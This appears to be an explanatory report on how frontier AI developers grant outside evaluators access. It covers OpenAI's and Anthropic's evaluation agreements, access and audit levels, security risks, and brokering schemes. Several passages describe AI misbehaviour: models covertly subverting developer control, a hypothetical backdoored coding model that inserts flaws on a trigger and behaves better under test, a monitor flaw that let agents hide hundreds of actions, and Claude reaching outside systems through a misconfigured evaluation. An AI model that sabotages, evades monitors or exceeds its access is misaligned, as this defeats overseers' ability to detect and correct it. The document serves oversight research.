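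By late November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment and one on automated research. It labeled both as external reviews, as it had its reviews before the agreement, and had not yet listed any publication as the embedded team's work. The no-veto term will first be seriously tested when that team wants to publish something Anthropic would rather keep private.

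### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was negotiating with its own evaluators, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's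 intellectual property, which he denied.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and said that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext to scale back its work with METR.

OpenAI rejected this account. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it agreed with the letter that models must stay open to monitoring.

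Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not explained what the breach was and that the three researchers did not respond to NPR's interview requests. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* says that most outside commentators sided with the researchers. Those commentators had not seen the evidence either. OpenAI did not withdraw from METR, which it named the following month as one of four evaluators.

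The dismissals could still make those evaluators' jobs harder. Embedded evaluators depend on employees to explain systems and point out problems that nobody has written down. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, employees may say less to evaluators if they believe a careless conversation could get them fired. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator.

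### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. California had recently sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI said the assessments would support its commitments under the White House accord.

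The table lists the terms that the newsletter thezvi quotes or describes, with a few details from ITPro, Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A "checkpoint" is a version of a model saved partway through training. "Reinforcement learning" is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

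| Evaluator | Question | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
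| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its own tests missed? | Not specified | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety documents and selected researchers | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
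| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings show about faults that arise in training? | Not specified | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Its team of six will have four months with training records to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control, that strong tests and attacks do not lead models to attempt this, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last two claims would be very hard to check from a finished model alone. This is a large improvement on the three days Apollo had to test Astra before its release.

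METR may choose its own priorities and experiments within the training run it was given. It had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". The largest run is a reasonable place to start, because serious new behaviour may well appear there, but METR can't tell from one run whether a problem it finds also occurred in others. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

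Transluce will examine tests that OpenAI relies on, and may find weaknesses that affect many models. In a follow-up, which is so far only a shared intention, Transluce would also learn how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. A good evaluation is of little use if the company ignores its result, so the follow-up could tell the public more than the first stage.

Goodfire's work looks least like an independent assessment. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi likens it to contract work but also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth over $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire should not count as an independent judge of models it helps fix.

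### How far this is from employee-like access

None of the four evaluators can read the Slack messages OpenAI's employees send one another. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR this was a glaring gap. She also said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. In her view, evaluators need these conversations because employees can tell them what they have missed.

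Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Employees therefore can't report a problem in confidence through Apollo.

Apollo may publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule can stop a mistaken remark from becoming a published finding. But it is a serious obstacle when an employee is the only source, because readers would learn that something was missing without learning what.

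OpenAI also approves the members of the research teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones. This lets it influence the result without editing the report, for instance by rejecting a researcher who has criticised the company. Nothing published so far indicates that OpenAI has done this.

A more basic gap, as Thezvi observes, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Evaluators with an employee's access could check this whenever they came across a reason to. Under the November agreements, an evaluator that found such a reason outside its agreed scope would need OpenAI's permission to pursue it.

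Balesni says he saw this kind of bargaining in his last week at OpenAI, when outside evaluators were negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why such talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Both men are in dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main point, because short assessments with fixed questions and approved contacts give evaluators less access than employees have.

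METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but they give it different access. At Anthropic, it has broad access and may discuss alignment risk with staff almost as a colleague would. At OpenAI, it has the records of one training run. METR is equally competent in both places, and OpenAI had already trusted it with internal code and confidential records over the summer, so the difference must come mainly from what each company was willing to offer.

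### The companies' defence

OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company wants to share what it learns so that the industry can develop good practice. OpenAI drew up its procedures with advice from the assessors. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not yet approved, and ask the company for a statement about things they learned informally.

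There was a precedent, though no agreed standard. Anthropic had published its terms with METR a month earlier, and METR had explained in October what it thought a proper assessment required. OpenAI could have used either as a starting point. It may have had good reasons not to, but the lack of a standard does not explain why it didn't.

Security is a more convincing reason. OpenAI's assessors will see unreleased models, training data and the systems that catch misbehaviour. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, described these as some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A leak could help a competitor, and details of the monitoring could help an attacker evade it. These risks justify supervised devices and limits on what evaluators copy or publish. It is less clear why they should prevent an evaluator from speaking privately to an employee about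 whether the company kept a safety commitment.

The claim that this is only a first phase may be right. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin considers the agreements reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a step towards evaluations with a better scope and wider permissions. Outsiders can check some of this in early 2027, when Transluce's second assessment is due and Apollo's four months should be ending. If OpenAI is serious, METR's next assignment should also cover more than a single training run.

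Anthropic's terms are broader but equally voluntary, so it is asking for a different kind of trust. In November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed the voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei regards the principles as a minimum. Altman's September pledge shows the weakness of relying on promises alone, because OpenAI offered its evaluators less than he had said it would, and they could only accept those terms or decline to take part.

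## How do access terms decide which evaluators can do the work?

When a developer decides how much access to offer, it also decides which evaluators can do the work. Goodfire could do very little of its work on models' internals through an ordinary chat interface, but SecureBio can test a model's knowledge of virology through one, as long as safeguards don't block its questions. The developer's security requirements limit the choice further, because a group without secure premises may never get more than a basic interface.

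### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common vocabulary for what evaluators get. It separates access to the model, information about the model, and time to study it.

"Black-box" access lets an evaluator send prompts to a model and read its answers, but not look inside it. It can include much more than a customer gets, such as checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to switch off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. Its main weakness is that an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the results depend heavily on which ones the evaluator chooses.

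"Grey-box" access reveals some of the model's workings. Evaluators can see how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, so they can estimate its behaviour more precisely with fewer tests. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on their own data. This can bring out dangerous abilities that prompts alone miss.

"White-box" access adds the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and its gradients (which show how small internal changes would affect its output). Charnock and colleagues expect this access to produce the most accurate evaluations. But when they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model, so the evidence for its value came from models that anyone can download.

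A developer can share information about its training data, deployment, safeguards and own test results. Some of this information changes how an evaluator interprets a result. For example, if a model fails to answer a dangerous question, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may show whether it lacked the knowledge or was instructed not to answer. Developers can also share very little. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, when full test reports would have let METR check this itself.

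Evaluators could get anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days, but Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given more than 20. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually use their existing tests to find obvious problems, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat those that failed. Apollo's four months at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026, are far longer. During a long evaluation, though, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer describe the version it releases.

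More of one kind of access can only partly make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who can see the model's word probabilities needs fewer tests, which saves time. But even the complete training data would not make a hidden trigger easy to find through prompts alone, and an evaluator with one week could not read most of that data.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels:

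- **AL1** gives black-box access, basic information and at least 20 business days. It supports only basic assurance, which may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2** adds grey-box access and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. It suits a model that is much more capable than its predecessor, and the paper argues that developers could offer it now.
- **AL3** adds white-box access, the developer's full internal test reports and more than 20 business days. It suits a large jump in ability where the decision to release depends on the result.

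Even AL1, the lowest level, is hard to meet because of its 20-day minimum, which matches the EU code of practice's figure for most evaluations. SecureBio had only four days with a helpful-only version of Astra, and the outside evaluations of Sonnet 4.5 also fell short of the minimum. A developer could give evaluators unusually open versions of its model and still not reach AL1.

The labels don't yet have a fixed meaning. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the same three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, but they put the model's raw reasoning and system prompt in AL2 instead of AL1. An evaluator whose contract promised "AL1 access" might therefore get the model's reasoning under one definition but not the other. For now, listing each item in the contract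 is safer.

### One question at two levels of access

Suppose a developer asks whether its new coding model hides any misbehaviour. The model almost always writes sound code, but inserts a security flaw whenever an unusual phrase appears in its instructions. Neither the developer nor the evaluators know about the phrase.

The first evaluator has black-box access. It gives the model 3,000 coding tasks, reads the reasoning and finds no sabotage. If the tasks are a random sample of the model's normal work, and the evaluator would recognise any sabotage, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model sabotages fewer than about one in 1,000 such tasks. At a rate of exactly one in 1,000, the probability of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.

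This is useful, but it still allows for nearly 1,000 acts of sabotage in a million tasks. The calculation also doesn't cover instructions that contain the phrase, because none of the test tasks contained it. An honest evaluator would report the limit for ordinary tasks and say that they could not rule out a hidden trigger, or a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

The second evaluator has white-box access and several more weeks. It runs the same tasks and gets the same result, then examines the model's internals. It trains a probe, a simple program that reads the activations, to recognise patterns that accompanied deception in known examples. It also changes the activations to provoke behaviour that no prompt had produced.

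If one of these changes makes the model insert the flaw, and the evaluator confirms that its own intervention did not create the behaviour, it can report a dangerous behaviour that ordinary tests missed. It still might not know the phrase or how often users would type it. If it finds nothing, it can report that methods that go beyond prompting also found no sign of sabotage. This is stronger evidence than the first evaluator's, but not proof, because a probe can miss kinds of deception that were not in its examples.

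Both reports would be honest, and the first might come from the more skilled team. Apollo's three-day assessment of Astra had limits similar to those of the first report. White-box access wouldn't help a team that only knows how to write prompts, so a developer that wants the second report needs to find an evaluator that can work with a model's internals and then give it access to them.

### From testing a model to auditing a company

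Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far the public can rely on an audit. Auditors need more access to provide a higher level of assurance. Even complete access to one model would not show whether the developer had secretly trained another or ignored its own release rules.

| Level | Length | Main access | What an auditor could conclude | What it could still miss |
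|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of a model; written statements from the company; some interviews | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that only sophisticated methods reveal; practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across the company | The developer's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
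| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything of concern | The developer has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on hardware; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The developer is keeping to a limit, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade detection; compromised hardware suppliers |

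Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if developers and others soon invested heavily in the necessary tools. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

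The higher levels also require a different kind of auditor, so an evaluator that does excellent work at AAL-1 might not qualify for any of them. One small team can carry out an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 requires an accredited organisation, perhaps with subcontractors for subjects such as biosafety. At AAL-3, several accredited auditors work with the company for years, and none is allowed to depend on a single client for its revenue. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement and security clearances.

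METR's access at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2 but does not meet AAL-3, because the company still decides whether METR may see the design of Anthropic's models.

### What a developer risks by opening up

Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which would have to grant such access itself, supported the project. The report identifies seven security risks. An outsider could steal the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it, or find a way past its safeguards. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that stays open after the evaluation ends.

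The report rates each kind of access against these risks. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because an attacker could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Even black-box access carries some risk, because someone could send a model a very large number of prompts and train a copy on the answers, a technique known as distillation.

The ratings rest partly on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are still hypothetical, and most of the examples come from outside safety evaluation. In one of the closest examples, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023 without adequate controls, and the complete model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

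Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree on background screening for staff, security training, rules for destroying data, and a duty to report breaches. A developer can also inspect an evaluator's security before giving it access, and forbid it to use what it learns for competitive purposes.

Technical measures can reduce the risk without reducing access. Accounts can expire automatically, and an interface can offer only the functions required for an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use some white-box methods remotely while the model stays on the developer's servers.

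Secure enclaves are protected areas of computer hardware that can hide the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, built by OpenMined, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Enclaves need to become more efficient at large computations before evaluators can rely on them for frontier models.

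Simpler precautions work now. When two researchers from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had them accompanied on site and lent them devices that stayed on the premises, CNA reported. They still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

These precautions mainly protect the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy too, and that both current practice and proposed reforms have largely overlooked this. If a developer can see an evaluator's test questions, it can train its next model to pass them. Session logs and company laptops make it more likely that the developer will see them. A developer that insists on these measures should also promise not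 to inspect or reuse the tests, although an evaluator would find it hard to check that the promise was kept.

### Are security requirements neutral?

A developer can apply the same security rules to every evaluator and still favour some over others. Secure premises and staff screening take a much larger share of a small non-profit's budget than of a large consultancy's. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, which puts international teams at a disadvantage.

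Some of the deepest access has gone to government institutes. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation details of how their safeguards worked, including known vulnerabilities. OpenAI writes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the US centre understand the system's design. The centre later found two vulnerabilities in the released product. It first thought they were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another technique in an attack that succeeded about half the time.

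Something other than security may explain this pattern. The institutes also bring knowledge that private evaluators lack, and Anthropic may have had commercial reasons to choose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. METR is much smaller than Accenture, yet Anthropic gave it deeper access than Accenture's Faculty. Familiarity explains these choices better than size, since Anthropic had worked with both before. A developer may reasonably treat an evaluator's good record of keeping the developer's secrets as evidence of security, but newcomers have no such record.

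People usually defend strict rules by arguing that a serious leak would end access for everyone. Outside partners have caused security problems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a worker at an Anthropic contractor used their access to reach Mythos, a restricted model, and shared it with colleagues. The group guessed the model's online location using information from a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach.

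Neither the contractor nor Mercor was a safety evaluator, and Meta's pause affected only the company that had lost the data. The case therefore supports the narrower claim that an organisation responsible for a leak can lose its access. A wider shutdown is still plausible while access is voluntary, because a developer worried about leaks could stop inviting evaluators.

Evaluators can also cause harm without leaking anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems back to evaluations that a single outside partner had built. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Developers are right to ask whether an evaluator can run dangerous tests safely, even if its ideas about what to test are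 excellent.

Strict access rules can weaken evaluation if they leave only a few familiar organisations able to do it. The effect depends largely on who has to provide the security. Requiring evaluators to have their own secure building excludes most small groups. If the developer supplies the room, laptops and accounts, as Anthropic did for METR, a small group mainly needs trustworthy people who can work there. This arrangement takes more of the developer's staff time, and it doesn't suit evaluators who live far away or need to keep their tests private. Developers could at least publish their requirements for each level of access, so that new evaluators know whether they need a secure building or only a few people who can pass a background check.

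## Can a broker or a standard form produce better matches?

Developers could list what they require, and evaluators what they need, on a standard form. A broker that is neither a developer nor an evaluator could then compare the completed forms and suggest pairs before either side spends weeks negotiating. Singapore has a brokering programme for organisations that build or use AI applications, but nobody appears to run one for frontier models.

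### How matching by template works

Developers and evaluators fill in the same fields. The broker removes the pairs that can't work and ranks the rest. The form below is an example.

| Field | Developer enters | Evaluator enters | What the broker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | The risk it wants examined | The risks it can examine, with past work | Strikes out pairs with no overlap |
| Method | The job, such as a capability test or a document review | The methods it can use | Strikes out unsuitable methods, ranks by experience |
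| Access | The most it will give | The least it needs | Strikes out pairs where the offer is too small |
| Dates | When the model is available, and for how long | When staff are free, and the shortest useful period | Strikes out pairs without enough shared time |
| Security | The precautions it requires | The precautions it has | Strikes out pairs unless the developer can supply what is missing |
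| Ties | Its investors and business partners | Its clients, shareholdings and staff's former employers | Strikes out disqualifying ties, ranks by the rest |
| Publication terms | What it wants to redact or approve | What it insists on publishing | Strikes out incompatible terms, ranks by freedom to publish |

A standard form saves a lot of conversations. With six developers and 30 evaluators, there are 180 possible pairs, but a broker would need only 36 completed forms to compare them all. Each match would still need a contract to settle the details.

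Neither a standard form nor a broker can make developers give evaluators more time. If evaluators followed AEF-1 and entered 20 business days as their minimum, while developers offered a week, the broker would have to reject almost every pair. Evaluators that wanted the work would soon enter a lower number. The broker could at least publish how many pairs it rejected for lack of time.

The broker would also have to check the answers. Evaluators have a reason to overstate their expertise, and a developer may not keep to the terms it entered. For example, SecureBio got less time with Astra than OpenAI had agreed to.

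No programme for frontier models appears to publish a matching form or a rule for ranking evaluators. Anthropic's four requirements and three tiers come closest, but they set out what one developer wants, not how it chooses between qualified evaluators. A shared form would let evaluators state their terms at the same time. But developers would have to agree to use it, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that they now control the terms even when they don't pay for the work.

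Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes that people who find a flaw in an AI system report it on a standard form to a central body, which would pass the report to the companies affected. This could work well because similar systems often share a flaw. But the form would only share findings after someone has tested a system, so it wouldn't help decide who should test it.

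### Singapore's pilot

The best-documented attempt at brokering is the Global AI Assurance Pilot. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched it in February 2025. By May it had brought together 17 organisations that had built or were using AI applications ("deployers") and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore.

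The pilot tested applications rather than frontier models. These applications included an airport chatbot, a tool that summarised medical reports for a hospital and an assistant for investigating money laundering. Each was built on an existing language model, and the deployers wanted to know whether it worked reliably in their own setting. The most common concern was inaccurate output, which the pairs tested for in 15 of the 17 cases.

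Participants emailed an expression of interest, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, a one-page introduction to the scheme. Some deployers and testers then paired up on their own, and the Foundation helped to match the others. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) doesn't give the number of pairs formed each way or explain how the Foundation chose its matches, so we can't tell how much the Foundation contributed as a broker.

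The matches were not all one to one. AIDX, a testing firm, worked on three applications, while PwC and Resaro worked on two each. Two applications had two testers, and one firm, Ragas, gave expert advice without being matched with a deployer.

The pilot had five ground rules. An application had to use at least one large language model or multi-modal model (one that also handles material such as images or sound), and it had to be in use or intended for use. The work had to be technical testing rather than a check of the deployer's procedures, and it had to cover the application, not just the underlying model. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. These rules determined who could take part, but not which testers should work with which deployers.

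#### Fit

The report does not measure how well the partners suited each other. IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results, so they could not judge whether another tester would have found more.

Some pairings look sensible. At Changi Airport, two testers looked for different faults. PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot with thousands of hostile prompts, while Guardrails AI simulated different kinds of user to find unusual questions that the chatbot handled badly. At Changi General Hospital, SoftServe checked both the facts that the application extracted from medical reports and its final recommendations, which made it easier to find the source of an error. But the pilot's organiser selected these examples, and nobody tried a different tester on the same application for comparison.

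A form with questions about data, access and security might have revealed some of the pairs' problems before the partners committed themselves. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Five reported problems with confidentiality, privacy or security, and five with the software connection to the application. Most testers had their own testing platform, which was hard to install inside a deployer's network in the time available.

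A form would have helped less with deciding what to test. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris said running tests was the easy part, while knowing which ones to run and how to interpret them was hard. The pairs spent so long on this that they had little time left for testing, and most used only a few hundred test cases. Some pairs worked through a long list of possible risks to find the ones that mattered. A deployer can't fill in the "risk domain" field accurately if it needs a tester's help to identify the risk. This should be less of a problem for frontier developers, which usually already have a list of dangerous capabilities, although they can also overlook a risk.

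#### Cost

Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours. Participants reported their computing costs inconsistently, but the AI Verify Foundation thought these were small. Its report gives no figures for testers' fees, and its later guidance suggests that some testers worked for free.

These numbers are a poor guide to the cost of evaluating a frontier model. A hundred hours is about two and a half weeks' work for one person, which would cost far less than the most limited audit Brundage and colleagues propose.

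### From a pilot to a permanent sandbox

On 7 July 2025 the Foundation made the pilot permanent as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which accepts requests to join at any time. The sandbox also tests AI applications rather than the underlying models.

The process is now more explicit. Deployers and testers submit their interest, and the AI Verify Foundation assesses the submissions. It then introduces deployers to testers based on "objectives, scope and preference", but doesn't publish how much each of these counts. After commercial talks, the deployer and tester decide whether to work together. If they do, they have three months to complete the tests and write a case study.

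AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out entry criteria for both testers and applications. Testers must show technical expertise in designing tests and running them at scale, and must understand how testing an application differs from testing a model. An application must add something new to what IMDA and the Foundation know, such as an industry or type of risk that the pilot did not cover. This is a reasonable way to choose research cases, but it could exclude a company with an ordinary chatbot in a familiar industry, even one that badly needs a tester.

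The Foundation charges nothing for its introductions or guidance, but testers may charge the deployer. In 2025 IMDA and the Foundation were working towards covering part of these fees. They planned to give the money to the deployer, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. This would make testing cheaper but wouldn't make testers more independent, because the deployer would still choose and pay them.

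Test results stay confidential unless the participants ask to share them with a regulator or the organisers. Participants publish other details in a standard format, including the risks they considered, their methods, the difficulties they met and the effort involved. Another deployer can use these case studies to see whether a tester has handled a similar application, but not to judge the severity of the faults it found. Taking part does not earn the application a certificate.

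The move to continuous applications may make some matches worse. With a single group of applicants, a broker can compare everyone before it suggests any pairs. If it introduces people as they arrive, an early applicant may take a tester that a later one needs more. This may not matter much in Singapore, where one firm can serve several deployers, but it would if each tester had time for only one.

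A hospital or bank may not know any AI testing firms, so a broker's introduction saves it a search. OpenAI and Anthropic already know the leading evaluators, and mostly negotiate with them over access, time and the right to publish. A frontier broker that only made introductions would therefore help newcomers more than established evaluators such as METR. It would be more useful to the established ones if it could also negotiate terms.

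### The Oxford criteria

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to divide the work among government institutes, AI companies, academics and third-party organisations. The memo, published by an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, considers who should create an evaluation, not who should run it. The two jobs overlap, because people who run a test or interpret its results may need to know how it was built.

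The memo's abstract refers to nine criteria, but the text numbers eight. Four concern the risk:

- The subject expertise required, which can be considerable even for a simple set of virology questions.
- The sensitivity of the information, including whether the work requires a security clearance. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating this, since much of the work on biological risk uses no classified material.
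- The urgency of the evaluation. If serious harm could come soon and no good test exists, speed matters more.
- The incentive to prevent the harm. The worse the possible outcome, the more the creator's interests should agree with the public's.

The other four concern the method:

- The access to the model that the creator needs. If the developer plans to let anyone download and retrain the model, the creator needs to be able to retrain it too.
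- The cost, including data, specialists and computing power.
- The technical skill required, for example in prompting a model or studying its internal workings.
- How easily somebody else can verify that the evaluation works, which depends partly on how well its creator documents it.

The memo's sorting has two steps. The first is to identify which actors have the skills, information, access and money to create the evaluation. The second is to choose the most suitable of them, based on who is likely to produce an effective evaluation fastest or most efficiently, and who is independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. If a capable actor's interests conflict with the public's, the choice also depends on whether a public body could detect a faulty evaluation, and how long that would take.

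Thurnherr and colleagues recommend who should handle two evaluations of biological risk. The first tests whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. They assign it to government institutes because it requires deep access to the model and possibly classified information. The second measures how much a model helps people who use only unclassified information. It requires biologists but little access to the model, so they recommend that governments fund several third parties to create such tests. They would also consider requiring AI companies to create some, as long as outsiders could verify them.

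The framework by Thurnherr and colleagues helps a developer choose between types of organisation, but not between two biosecurity non-profits. Its criteria have no weights, so they don't settle whether to choose a fast company with a strong commercial interest or a slower but independent institute. This conflict could arise with a test for biological weapons, which may be both urgent and too important to leave to an interested party. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is not detailed enough to settle every such decision, and that several criteria depend on risks researchers still understand poorly.

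### The case for a public broker

The memo also recommends that government institutes or other public bodies consider acting as brokers between AI companies and third-party evaluators. It recommends this for risks whose harm would fall mainly on the public, such as catastrophic misuse. The broker could negotiate model access for the evaluator. It would also see the contracts and could check whether evaluators were examining the right risks.

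A broker that had negotiated for several evaluators would know which terms a developer had accepted before. This would be an advantage because OpenAI keeps its terms with each evaluator confidential, but the broker could use the knowledge only if its own agreements allowed it.

The memo also suggests that brokering could make evaluators less dependent on money from AI companies, but this part of its argument is weaker. Negotiating better access doesn't change who pays, and an evaluator that relies on one developer for its income will still want that developer to hire it again. To change this, the broker would need its own money or control over who gets the next job. Some of the memo's many authors worked for Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK institute, all of which could gain from more public support for evaluation.

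A government institute would also have interests of its own. The UK AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements, so it might hesitate to press a developer hard to give another evaluator access if that could endanger its own access. Singapore's Foundation avoids this conflict because it leaves all the testing to its partners.

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a broker with wider powers. They feared that uncoordinated evaluators would duplicate work and leave some risks uncovered. They also expected developers to look for the evaluators with the lowest standards. Their consortium of developers and evaluators would divide the work on each frontier model according to evaluators' strengths, and could set prices so that less popular risks attracted enough specialists.

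The consortium might also hide evaluators' identities from developers, so that an evaluator could reject a model without fear of losing future work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that this was realistic in a field where most people know each other. Anonymity would be even harder to maintain for embedded evaluators. Fixed prices may also conflict with competition law unless a government makes an exception.

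### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, developer A needs a biological risk evaluation, B needs a cyber risk evaluation, and C needs an evaluation of the risk that people lose control of its model. Each evaluator has time for only one job before the models' release dates, and the broker's rules exclude any evaluator that has another contract with the developer.

| | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y | Evaluator Z |
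|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A: biology | Suitable | Lacks the expertise | Lacks the expertise |
| Developer B: cyber | Suitable | Suitable | Lacks the expertise |
| Developer C: loss of control | Lacks the expertise | Lacks the expertise | Has the expertise, but also a contract with C |

If B moves first and picks X, A has nobody who can examine biological risk, and Y has no work because A doesn't need a cyber specialist. C can't use Z, so only one pair forms.

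A broker that sees all the forms would notice that A has one suitable evaluator while B has two. It would match A with X and B with Y, so two developers would get an evaluation instead of one. C would stay unmatched either way.

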